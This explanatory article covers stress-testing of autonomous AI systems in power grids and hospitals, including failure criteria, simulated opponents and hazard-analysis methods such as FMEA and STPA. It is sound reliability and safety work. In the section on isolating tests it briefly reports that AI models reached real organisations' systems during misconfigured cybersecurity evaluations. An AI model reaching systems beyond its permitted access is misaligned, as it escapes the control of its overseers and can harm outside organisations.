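# Stress-testing autonomous AI systems in energy, healthcare and other critical industries

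## What a stress test of an autonomous AI system is

A stress test of an autonomous AI system puts the system under rare, degraded or hostile conditions to see whether and how it fails. Engineers run such tests, mostly in simulation, before they let software act where a mistake can injure people or cut off an essential service. The tests are meant to find failures, including ones that would almost never appear in an ordinary benchmark, which measures how often a system succeeds at typical tasks.

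In a power grid, a line can carry only so much current before it overheats. When a line nears its limit, operators can reroute power by changing how lines connect at a substation, or can tell one generator to produce less and another more. Finding a good combination of these actions quickly is hard, and researchers have trained controllers to do it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) compared controllers in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, while an opposing program kept disconnecting lines. Losing one line could start a cascading failure elsewhere in the grid, so a bad switching action at that moment can turn a local overload into a blackout.

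In the hospital case, an AI agent (here, a language model that can call software tools) has to look up a patient's most recent potassium value and order a replacement dose if the value is low. *ART* (2026), a benchmark for medical AI agents, includes this task. Its analysis of failures on an older benchmark, MedAgentBench, found that agents did not reliably pick the newest laboratory result, apparently because their queries left out the instruction to sort. An agent that reads last week's low value may order potassium for a patient whose level has since recovered, and too much potassium can stop the heart.

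### Why a good average is weak evidence

Both systems could make these mistakes and still score well. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If one in a thousand is harmful, it makes a harmful decision about every three and a half days.

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. If agents A and B each succeed on 90% of attempts, agent A might always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, while agent B fails one attempt in ten on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by running each task several times, taking its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Agent A scores 1 and agent B, over many runs, scores 0.64. A hospital could avoid giving agent A the tasks it fails, but it couldn't do the same with agent B, which can fail on any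 task.

Counting failed tasks also ignores severity, since a misformatted date and a tenfold overdose each count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks, and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy climbed. The tasks were general office work and customer service, so the result is suggestive at best for power grids and hospitals.

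In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 clinical tasks from MedAgentBench five times each with every input held fixed. In one configuration of a small open model, the agent placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of those, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark returned "fail" all five times, so the score concealed different ways of going wrong. However, no task in the study combined five passes with a real change in what the agent ordered. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such divergence exists, and say their rates do not generalise.

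As models get stronger, their average scores improve and their remaining failures become harder to detect. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi et al., 2026) reports that frontier agents pass 97–99% of patient conversations on clinical safety. The weakest agent fails about one conversation in six, roughly a hundred times as often as the safest agents, which would put the safest at about one failure in 600. At that rate, a test of 100 typical conversations would find no failures about five times in six.

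### The test loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out the four-part structure that most of this work shares.

- The system under test is the AI system together with whatever guards, interfaces and people the test includes. (A guard is a separate check that can block, correct or replace the AI system's action while it runs.)
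- The environment is what the system acts on, such as a simulated grid or a copy of a record server.
- A disturbance is anything the test changes in the system's inputs or surroundings. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of others and the weather as examples.
- The failure criterion is the exact rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure.

At each step the system receives an observation and acts, the environment moves to its next state, and the tester may introduce a disturbance. At the end, the tester applies the criterion to the whole history. A sequence of disturbances x produces a history of states f(x), and the run is a failure if f(x) ∉ ψ, where ψ is the set of histories that meet the safety requirement. The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day,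 there are 10²⁸⁸ possible sequences. Testers usually treat the system as a black box, which means they give it inputs and observe only its outputs. Formal verification can prove that no disturbance causes a failure, but it is difficult to scale to large neural networks.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) ran this loop on a Grid2Op controller in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They falsified the measurements the controller received but left the grid itself unchanged. One program falsified readings at random, replacing them with zero or multiplying them by an error factor, for half an hour on average. In most settings, the controller still kept the grid running for more than 90% as long as it did undisturbed. This fell below 30% when the testers used a program that had learned, through reinforcement learning, when to falsify readings and which ones to choose. Passing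 a stress test therefore means little unless one knows which disturbances the testers tried.

The definition of failure matters just as much. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct MedAgentBench runs and planted one clinical error in each copy. In 38 copies, the error was to delete a laboratory check but keep the order that depended on it. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want failure to include unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. They also count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a human. They say a reliability claim also needs a stated operating envelope, which is the range of conditions the system has to work in, and evidence that stops counting once the model, its tools or its instructions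 change.

Language-model agents don't fit this loop well because the formula f(x) assumes that the same disturbances always produce the same history, and repeated runs by Bellibatlu and colleagues show that they may not. Setting the model to always choose its most probable next word only partly helps. On a private machine, that setting gave identical answers within each of their twelve trial cells, but with other traffic on the same server, four of the twelve gave more than one answer. A tester therefore has to count the model's randomness among the disturbances, or repeat every test and report the failure rate.

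### Three questions a test can answer

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, and a given test may settle one of them while leaving the others open.

To find out whether the system can fail, the tester looks for any sequence of disturbances x for which f(x) ∉ ψ. This is called falsification. To find the most likely failure, the tester assigns each sequence a probability p(x), from data or expert judgement, and looks for the failing sequence with the highest p(x). Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning for this search. The probability of failure is the total probability of all failing sequences, written P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], where 1{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

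In an invented example, a grid has no disturbance on a given day with probability 0.95, a faulty meter with probability 0.04, a line outage with probability 0.009, and both faults together with probability 0.001. The controller handles a faulty meter but fails whenever a line goes out. Falsification may return either failing case, including the rarer double fault. The most likely failure is a line outage alone. The failure probability is 0.010, or about one day in a hundred, and a repair that handled line outages alone would reduce it to 0.001.

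If p(x) is wrong, the estimated failure probability will be wrong too, no matter how many simulations are run. Attacks are a harder case, because an attacker chooses the most damaging disturbance, and no frequency table describes that choice. The learned falsifications of Tjhay and colleagues show that the controller can fail and how badly, but not how often. A search that finds no failure does not by itself prove that the system is safe, and the Stanford AI Lab lists how confident one can be in a system's safety after such a search as an open problem.

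### Advice, approval and unsupervised action

One of the errors that Ghafouri planted was a potassium order ten times too large. If the agent only gives advice, the error does harm when a clinician copies it into an order. If the agent drafts the order for a human to approve, the error does harm when that person approves it without checking carefully. If the agent acts unsupervised, the order stands unless a guard stops it. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

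Human approval, however, does not catch every error. An approver can reject only what appears on the screen, so they cannot catch an order that the agent silently omits. If they see only the finished order, they also cannot tell that the agent skipped a laboratory check. Ghafouri tested this with six language models as reviewers. When shown only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs as faulty. They could not tell a correct run from a faulty one with the same answer, and neither could a human, because the two look identical. People also trust plausible output. Pan and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is wrong even though every component appears to work. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

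The test design should therefore specify the system's level of autonomy. Tjhay and colleagues envisage a system that advises a dispatcher, who receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and may accept it, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative. Their simulation had no dispatcher, and the controller's choices took effect directly, so they measured unsupervised action. A dispatcher might have caught some of the bad recommendations, or might have accepted them without scrutiny.

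### Hazard, failure scenario, robustness and resilience

Safety engineers separate a dangerous state from the harm it may cause. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state that, combined with worst-case conditions in the surroundings, will lead to a loss such as death, injury or property damage. An overloaded power line that nobody is relieving is a hazard, and it may cause a blackout on a hot, windless afternoon. An active potassium order for a patient who does not need potassium is a hazard even if a nurse later cancels it.

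A failure scenario is a sequence of conditions and actions that ends in a defined failure. For example, a meter stops sending data, the controller reads zero flow on a fully loaded line and takes no action, and the line disconnects.

Robustness is how well performance holds up under disturbance. Resilience is how well and how fast a system recovers after its performance has dropped. A smaller drop can take longer to recover from, as one simulated episode from Tjhay and colleagues shows. They tracked how closely the disturbed grid resembled the same grid without interference. The controller brought the grid back within about 20 steps (100 minutes) after one large departure, but took about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) after a later, smaller one.

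### Where the practice comes from

The practice of defining failure in advance and counting failures against time in use comes from reliability engineering. In the *STPA Primer*, Leveson (2013) writes that most traditional methods of hazard analysis are more than 50 years old and argues that they focus on components that break because they are based on reliability theory. Her alternative, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Pan and colleagues think the older tools, including FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), still work for AI if engineers reinterpret the terms. For example, exposure may mean tool calls instead of miles, and a repair may mean retraining.

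Aviation and nuclear power added an explicit focus on rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the thousands of failure modes that the US nuclear regulator has modelled for reactors. Automated search for failures also has roots in aviation, where researchers applied adaptive stress testing to aircraft collision avoidance in 2015.

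The idea of planting faults on purpose comes from software testing. In mutation testing, which dates from 1978, programmers insert known errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them. Ghafouri does the same to clinical runs. Many researchers in this field call stress testing "safety validation", and a talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, used the two terms as synonyms.

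Analysts first define the system's boundary and what counts as failure, and set up a simulator. They then list failure scenarios by hand, have a computer search for more, and estimate how probable failure is. Engineers fix what they can and test again. Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and how much authority the system gets at first. This decision is often based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

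## Setting up the test: boundaries, failure criteria and simulators

An invented example is a controller that relieves overloaded lines on a regional grid with 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and a battery. Every five minutes it receives the loading of each line, which is the current in the line divided by the most the line can carry without overheating. It also receives the output of each generator, the demand in each area, the charge left in the battery and the maintenance schedule, but no demand forecast.

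When any line's loading passes 0.95, the controller may rearrange the connections at one substation, reconnect a line, change the output of generators or use the battery. It may not cut off customers. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same threshold and the same limit of one substation per step in simulated grids designed with grid operators.

The controller acts without prior approval, but a guard calculates the effect of each action and blocks any that would overload another line. A dispatcher can reverse any action, or switch the controller off and run the grid by hand.

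The operating envelope covers demand up to last year's peak, measurements no more than five minutes old, and at most one unplanned line outage at a time. The outage limit follows the "N-1" principle that a grid must keep working after losing any one component. Outside the envelope, the controller must alert the dispatcher and stop acting. Testers should deliberately exceed these limits, because the controller may not detect a second outage.

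### Drawing the boundary

The system under test could be the controller alone, the controller with its guard, or the controller, guard and dispatcher together. Testing the controller with its guard shows how often the combination fails, and repeating the test without the guard shows how much safety depends on it. If the guard blocks 50 bad actions a day, a single software fault in the guard could let all 50 through each day.

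Testers should include whatever they leave outside the boundary among the disturbances. A tester who leaves out the meters and assumes perfect readings will miss the kind of failure that Tjhay and colleagues caused by falsifying measurements.

The boundary also limits the period a test covers. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, simulated the loss of each of ten lines at every step and checked for overloads before the controller could react. This measured how well the controller had prepared the grid for an outage, but not how well it could deal with one.

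### From a harm to a safety margin

The harm in this case is that people lose electricity, perhaps in a hospital. A simulator of lines and generators can't measure that harm, so testers choose an earlier event that it can measure, such as an overload. A workable failure criterion is that a run fails if any line carries more than its rated capacity (a loading above 1).

A run's safety margin is 1 minus its highest line loading. Suppose the highest loadings at three successive steps are 0.82, 0.97 and 1.04. The margin is 1 − 1.04 = −0.04, so the run is a failure. If the run had ended after two steps, the margin would have been 0.03, a narrow pass.

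Corso and colleagues describe how testers write such criteria in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. One of their examples requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A computer can then use the formula to calculate a margin called "robustness", a narrower use of the word than usual.

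A graded margin can guide a search toward failures. Suppose a fault in one meter leaves the example controller with a margin of 0.30, and the same fault in another meter leaves 0.03. Both runs pass, so a search that records only pass or fail cannot distinguish them. A search that uses the margin will concentrate on the second meter, for example by making its fault last longer. This guidance matters most when failures are rare, because random search may then take too long to find any.

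Margins can also mislead a search when a criterion combines several quantities, because the one with the largest numbers can outweigh the rest. Testers can rescale the quantities, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing each one's range, which testers may not know in advance.

A margin based on the worst line also ignores every other line, so a run with one line at 1.04 scores the same as a run with ten lines at that level. Omnes and colleagues faced this problem when combining the results of their simulated outages into one score. They weighted worse outages more heavily, so that the worst 20% carried 95% of the total weight. With ten lines, a controller that is unprepared for one outage gets about 22% of the maximum score, compared with 90% under a plain average and zero under a worst-case score.

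### What a criterion can hide

A controller that never acts would pass a criterion that counts only harmful actions. The loading criterion avoids this because it counts an overload whether the controller caused it or failed to relieve it. However, a controller can then fail because of an overload that no permitted action could have prevented. Testers can check for this by replaying the run with other actions.

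The failure criteria also need a rule for how long an overload can last. In the simulations of Marchesini and colleagues, a line disconnects once it has been over its limit for more than two steps. A single step at 1.04 would therefore fail the loading criterion but pass one that counted only disconnected lines. A criterion could instead require every overload to end within ten minutes. It needs a deadline because no finite run can disprove a requirement that overloads end "eventually".

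Keeping the grid running is too weak a criterion by itself. Marchesini and colleagues score controllers by how long they keep it running, but the controllers they trained without a fixed limit on overloads exceeded that limit.

Criteria can also miss needless actions. A controller that rearranges a substation every five minutes may have the same margin as one that does so twice a day. Marchesini and colleagues note that experts disagree about how often operators can switch equipment without wearing it out. A daily limit on switching would be a sensible second criterion for the example controller.

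Requests for help need the same treatment, since a controller that alerts the dispatcher constantly is of little use. Grid2Op, the grid simulator from the earlier examples, has a scoring rule for this. Before each step, the controller may raise an alert for a line, meaning that it expects the grid to fail if that line goes out. If the line then goes out, the rule gives these points:

| | Grid survives | Grid fails |
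|---|---|---|
| Controller raised an alert | −1 | +2 |
| Controller raised no alert | +1 | −10 |

If the chance of failure is p, an alert earns 3p − 1 points on average and silence earns 1 − 11p, so an alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. The four numbers imply a judgement about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed warning, and grid operators should make that judgement. The rule also scores an alert only if the line goes out, a gap that leaves false alarms about other lines unpenalised.

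Some failures appear only over a longer period. *Opponent Modeling*, a page in the Grid2Op simulator's documentation, gives the example of a battery that can relieve an overload after a line outage. The grid looks secure at any single step because the battery could act, but if the outage lasts four hours and the battery can run for only one, the grid is not secure over the whole period. A test of the example controller should therefore run at least as long as the outages it simulates.

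### Modelling disturbances

Records give a first estimate of how likely each disturbance is. If the example grid had 118 unplanned line outages in ten years, each of its 59 lines went out 0.2 times a year on average. That average doesn't show the difference between a line through a forest and a line across open fields, or that a line is more likely to fail in a storm than on a calm day. A better model makes the probability depend on conditions such as wind and loading.

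Records are of little use for estimating the likelihood of events that have hardly ever happened. A power line with no outages in ten years could still fail. Engineers who know the equipment can estimate that chance, preferably as a range. Testers can then repeat the analysis at both ends of the range. If the conclusion changes, they need better evidence before they rely on it.

Treating disturbances as independent is the most dangerous shortcut. Suppose two lines hang from the same towers and each is out on 1% of days. If the outages were independent, both lines would be out on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But if half of each line's outages come from storms that bring down both, both are out on at least one day in 200, which is at least 50 times as often. The example controller would then leave its operating envelope and hand over to the dispatcher nearly twice a year.

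Such a storm is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several components or safeguards at once. It might also cut the communications link that carries meter readings from the area, so the controller would lose two lines and the data on them at the same time. A model that samples line outages and meter faults independently would almost never produce this case. Testers need to model the storm itself and have it cause both the outages and the meter faults.

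### Choosing a test environment

Most teams use several environments, because each shows something that the others miss.

| Environment | What it can reveal | Cost | How to check its fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | How the controller handles real, untidy inputs, and where it would have differed from the operators | Low | Look for gaps, corrected values and past interventions in the records |
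| Simulator | What follows from an action, including under conditions too rare or dangerous to try | High to build, low per run | Feed in a recorded day and compare calculated line flows with measured ones |
| Digital twin: a simulator that live measurements keep matched to one real installation | How the grid would respond in its present state | Constant upkeep of the model and its data links | Compare its predictions with what then happens |
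| Hardware in the loop: real devices connected to a simulated grid | Delays, lost messages and device faults | Equipment and staff, and tests that run no faster than real time | Compare the devices' timing with logs from the field |
| Silent running: the controller receives live data but its actions have no effect | Faults in live data, and disagreements with dispatchers | Months of waiting and review | Confirm that its inputs and their timing match those it would get in service |

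Historical records don't show what would have happened if the controller had made a switch that the operators didn't. Past interventions can also remove the problem under test from the records. Suppose operators once told a wind farm to cut its output because a line was near its limit. The records show the lower output, so on replay the line looks fine and the controller has nothing to do. Grid2Op's model is designed for data without this distortion. Its inputs are what each generator would produce and each consumer would use if lines had unlimited capacity, and it calculates the resulting flows.

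Silent running has the same weakness, since the dispatcher's actions affect the data the controller receives next, but it tests the real data feed, which a simulator usually replaces with a clean copy. A digital twin can calculate the effect of an action on today's grid, but if it takes its data from the same faulty meter as the controller, both will be wrong in the same way.

The choice of environment limits the choice of search method. According to Corso and colleagues, some methods need only a score at the end of each run, while others have to return the simulation to an exact earlier state and branch from there. Restoring an earlier state is easy in some software but very hard with physical equipment. Speed also limits the choice, since a search that needs 1,000 simulated days would take nearly three years with hardware in the loop. A practical approach is to search in a fast simulator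 and then reproduce the worst failures on hardware.

Fidelity checks should concentrate on stressed days, because a simulator can match quiet days well and still be wrong near the limits. If calculated loadings are typically within 0.03 of measured ones, a margin of 0.02 is not a clear pass, because the error could be larger than the margin. Hospitals face the same choices when they test insulin dosing on simulated patients and AI agents on copies of record systems.

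### Grid2Op and its simulated opponents

RTE, the French transmission operator, developed the grid simulator Grid2Op, which joined LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy programme, in 2025 (Donnot, 2025, *Powering Up Open Innovation*). At each step of a run, the simulator applies the controller's action, calculates the flows and disconnects any line whose overload is too heavy or lasts too long. The run ends early if a customer or generator loses its connection, if part of the grid splits off, or if the flow equations have no solution.

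Users can replace the supplied data with past data from a real grid, and a fast flow calculation with a more accurate one. Testers can then find a failure using the fast calculation and check whether it persists with the accurate one.

Grid2Op also separates unsuitable actions into types. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) gives the examples of reconnecting a line under maintenance, which is illegal, and connecting a component that doesn't exist, which is ambiguous. Testers should count these attempts separately. If the simulator discards them, the grid may look healthy even though the controller keeps issuing impossible commands.

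Each scenario is a fixed series of demand and generation, so testers can repeat it exactly. But as Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues point out, the controller keeps facing the same situations. Simulated opponents add variety by disconnecting lines without warning. An unrestricted opponent could always win by cutting every line to a customer, so Grid2Op gives opponents a budget, a list of lines they may attack and a minimum time between attacks.

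Omnes and colleagues designed the opponent for a 2020 competition. It cuts one power line a day, at a random time, for four hours. Lines carrying more than their usual load are more likely to be cut, so a line with a load of 0.90 and an average of 0.45 is twice as likely to be cut as one whose load and average are both 0.60. This makes the attacks dangerous while spreading them across the grid. To keep the competition from being too hard, the designers limited attacks to ten lines whose maintenance outages the controllers had already encountered.

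Under these rules, the opponent never cuts two lines at once, so it can't reproduce the storm described above. Its rate of one outage a day is a design choice, not an estimate of how often real lines fail. Grid2Op also represents most causes of unplanned outages as the same event, a disconnected line, which discards the information about which lines would fail together. A newer type of opponent attacks several areas of the grid, but testers who want to simulate a storm still have to specify which neighbouring lines it disconnects.

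Surviving a random opponent doesn't show that a grid meets the N-1 principle either. A full check of the example grid would start an outage on each of 59 lines at each of 288 steps, or 16,992 cases for a single day. Marchesini and colleagues want future test environments to check every outage this way or to use opponents tailored to the controller under test.

They list other gaps between these simulations and real grids. Their largest grid has 118 substations, while a national operator may manage thousands of connection points. The data are realistic but synthetic. Simulated lines disconnect automatically after an overload, whereas real operators work hard to prevent overloads. Grid2Op's documentation describes it as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production. It works well for finding weaknesses and comparing controllers, but an operator would need a validated model of its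 own grid before trusting the margins.

The standard simulation also has no dispatcher. Bessa's *AINETUS* describes a European project that connects Grid2Op to a control-room interface, where operators can see the AI system's suggestions and decide whether to adopt them. This setup would let testers include the dispatcher within the test boundary.

### Isolating the test

A test that provokes dangerous behaviour must not be able to reach anything real. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Before a run starts, testers should confirm that connections from the test environment to outside systems fail. During the run, someone should be watching and able to stop it.

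Silent running needs particular care because it uses live data. The example controller should have a one-way connection that can carry measurements in but not commands out. A software setting that blocks its commands is weaker protection, since one mistaken change could turn the test into live operation. Simulated alarms should also stay off the dispatchers' working screens, where someone might respond to them.

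A separate group should withhold some test scenarios from the developers until the controller is final. If the developers train or adjust the controller on the same fixed scenarios used in the test, a good result may only show that the controller has learned those scenarios.

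## Listing failure scenarios with structured hazard analysis

Someone has to think of a failure scenario, such as a frozen meter or a storm, before anyone can simulate it. Engineers usually write the first list by hand, in meetings where people who know the equipment work through the system by a fixed procedure. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes four such procedures for the control systems of nuclear plants. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through the system's parts. In fault tree analysis, it works back from one bad event to its causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), it goes through the ways a quantity can deviate from its intended value. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), it goes through the commands that people and machines give.

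### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA starts with a list of parts or process steps. For each one, the team writes down how it could fail (its failure modes), what would cause each failure and what its effects would be. Most teams then score every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D), where 10 means the most severe, the most frequent and the hardest to detect. They multiply the three scores and address the failure modes with the highest products first.

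For the invented grid controller, one row could look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | Product | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on line B | Keeps sending its last reading with a fresh time stamp | Software fault in the meter | Controller sees a loading of 0.86 while the true value climbs past 1, and does nothing | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 | Compare each reading with a value calculated from neighbouring meters |

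The detectability score is high because the controller checks only that its readings are no more than five minutes old, and this reading always appears recent.

*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to pretreatment phases* (Broggi, Cantone and colleagues, 2013) applies the method to tomotherapy, a form of radiotherapy in which the radiation source circles the patient. Five staff members from a Milan hospital and two outside physicists divided treatment preparation into 58 steps and found 74 failure modes. Each member scored the failure modes alone for severity, occurrence and detectability, and then the group agreed on final scores. The team multiplied the three scores for each failure mode, and four of the products exceeded 125, a threshold that the team took from industry and called somewhat arbitrary. Forgetting to outline an organ that the beam should spare scored 8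 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detectability, which gave a product of 120, just below the threshold.

Multiplying the scores can rank failures in the wrong order. Suppose a regional blackout scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detectability, and a brief overload that trips no line scores 4, 5 and 4. The products are 60 and 80, so the team would work on the brief overload first.

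Multiplying the scores can mislead because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The hospital teams studied in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) used an occurrence scale on which 5 meant once in six months, 8 about once a month, and 9 once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore raises the product by 60% when a failure becomes six times as frequent, while going from 8 to 9 raises it by only 12.5% when a failure becomes eight or nine times as frequent. The product also doesn't show which scores produced it, since 24 different combinations give 60. It is safer to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, and to use the product at most for sorting the rest.

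Shebl and colleagues also checked what the teams had missed by comparing their lists with three years of incident reports. The teams, one in each of two English hospitals, had analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a team that goes through a process step by step can easily overlook the possibility that a step is skipped.

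An FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which every part works. Suppose the dispatcher lowers a generator's output to relieve line B just as the controller rearranges a substation for the same reason. Either action alone would be safe, but together they overload line C. Because no part has failed, the FMEA has no row for this accident. An FMEA is also harder to write for software. Engineers know from experience how a valve or a meter fails, but Teikari points out that the failure modes of software components are generally unknown. A team can write "controller chooses a bad action", but that is too vague for a tester to simulate.

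### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one undesired event, the top event, and works down to its causes. Analysts join the causes with AND gates, where all of them have to occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough.

Take as the top event an overload on line B that lasts more than ten minutes. This happens only if the controller fails to relieve the overload and the dispatcher fails to relieve it too. The controller fails if the meter on line B reads too low (M), if the guard wrongly blocks the right action (G), or if the controller chooses a useless action (C). The dispatcher fails if the same meter reads too low (M), if the alarm doesn't sound (A), or if other work takes up the dispatcher's attention (W). With a plus sign for OR and a multiplication sign for AND, the tree becomes:

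(M + G + C) × (M + A + W) = M + GA + GW + CA + CW

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of events that can cause the top event. Four of the five require two events. The fifth is a meter fault alone, which is enough because the controller and the dispatcher both rely on the meter.

If analysts know the probability of each basic event, they can calculate the probability of the top event. Suppose each of the five basic events has a 1% chance of occurring during an overload, independently of the others. The top event then has a probability of about 0.0104, or one in 96 overloads. An analyst who missed that the controller and the dispatcher share a meter, and gave them one each, would get about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. Fault trees are good at exposing this kind of common-cause failure if the analyst recognises the meter as the same event on both sides of the tree.

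Fault tree analysis does not help a team choose the top event, so the team won't draw a tree for a hazard it hasn't thought of. Trees also grow quickly. In Teikari's example, two pumps with four possible faults each already produce 16 cut sets. A standard tree also does not naturally represent the order or duration of events, and both matter when a battery has to last as long as an outage.

A trained controller's failure rate under a stated mix of conditions is a meaningful number, but it has to come from testing, so event C in the tree has no probability until someone runs the tests. Teikari would leave out the probability calculation for software, because a program is either correct or incorrect and has no failure rate in the way a pump does, but that is too strict for a trained controller. Event trees run in the opposite direction to fault trees, from an initial event such as a line outage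 to its possible outcomes, and analysts often use the two together.

### Hazard and operability studies

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. The team starts from a design drawing, divides the system into sections, and combines guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For example, "more" and "flow" give the deviation "increased flow". The team works out the consequences of each deviation. If a deviation could lead to an accident, the team lists its causes and the existing safeguards, and decides whether the safeguards are enough. The result is a table of deviations with their causes, effects and recommended changes. A study usually takes several weeks.

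Software needs different prompts. Engineers wrote 20 questions for a Korean reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a limit. The questions covered what would happen if, for example, a value arrived in the wrong unit or an operator reset a limit at the wrong time. Teikari reports that they asked every question about each of 19 software modules, a total of 380 questions about the single hazard that the system fails to shut the reactor down. In one module, they found that the software handled an out-of-range sensor value properly, but only after finishing all its other calculations. They judged this harmless to safety but poor for operation.

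Testers can turn these questions into test disturbances with little extra work. For the grid controller, the loading reading for line B could arrive late, frozen, in the wrong unit, or swapped with line C's. It could also be wrong but within range, such as 0.70 when the true value is 0.97, which a simple range check would miss. The random falsifications that Tjhay and colleagues used cover only part of this list.

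HAZOP gives more guidance than FMEA, but the team still has to pick suitable guidewords. HAZOP considers deviations one at a time, so it can miss harm that requires a combination of two. It can also miss cases where the system behaves as its designers intended but their intention was wrong.

### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA treats an accident as a loss of control. Yamaguchi and Thomas, in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, describe four steps.

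The team first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the grid controller, one loss is people losing electricity, and one hazard is a line carrying more than its rated capacity. The team then restates the hazard as a safety constraint that no line may exceed its rated capacity.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a map of who can command what and which information comes back. The dispatcher can overrule the controller or switch it off. The controller sends commands through the guard to switches, generators and the battery. Meters send readings to the controller, the guard and the dispatcher.

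In the third step the team takes each command and looks for circumstances that make it an unsafe control action. Four headings guide the search. For the command to discharge the battery and so relieve line B, they could give this:

| Heading | When the command is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given | Line B is above 0.95, no switching action can relieve it, and the battery stays idle |
| Wrongly given | The discharge pushes power onto line C, which is already nearly full |
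| Mistimed | The discharge starts after line B has disconnected, and the extra power flows onto other loaded lines |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | The battery runs empty long before the outage ends, or stops while line B still needs relief |

Finally, the team explains how each unsafe action could happen. The controller might stop the battery too soon because a frozen meter leads it to treat line B as recovered. The team also looks for ways a correct command could fail to be carried out, for instance if the battery receives the order to discharge but doesn't respond.

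The frozen meter leads to a scenario that a tester can run:

- **Start:** an evening with rising demand and a charged battery.
- **Disturbances:** line A goes out for four hours, and the loading of line B rises to 0.96. The controller discharges the battery, which takes off 0.10. The meter on line B then freezes at 0.86, with fresh time stamps, while demand pushes the true loading up to 0.94.
- **Expected weakness:** the controller stops the battery to save its charge. The guard uses the same meter, calculates a new loading of 0.96 and lets the command through. The true loading becomes 1.04.
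- **Failure criterion:** the true loading of line B, taken from the simulator and not from the meter, exceeds 1 at any step.
- **Comparison run:** the same outage with a working meter, to check that the outage alone doesn't cause the failure.

Testers can then vary when the meter freezes and how much charge is left in the battery. The FMEA row above already identified the frozen meter. The STPA table adds a command that the frozen reading makes dangerous, and tracing the causes shows that the guard makes the same error as the controller.

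Yamaguchi and Thomas give a medical example in which a tomotherapy operator starts the machine with the wrong patient on the table. They found five explanations, including an intercom connected to the wrong room, a late schedule change, and a shift change after which the new operator assumes someone has already checked the patient's identity. One requirement they derived was that the machine stay locked until the patient's wristband matches the treatment file. Another was a test to confirm that the machine stays locked when the wristband doesn't match.

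STPA produces no probabilities, and its results depend on the map. If the team forgets that maintenance crews can also switch lines, the analysis will omit all of the crews' commands. Teikari rates the expertise required for STPA as high, compared with medium for FMEA and HAZOP.

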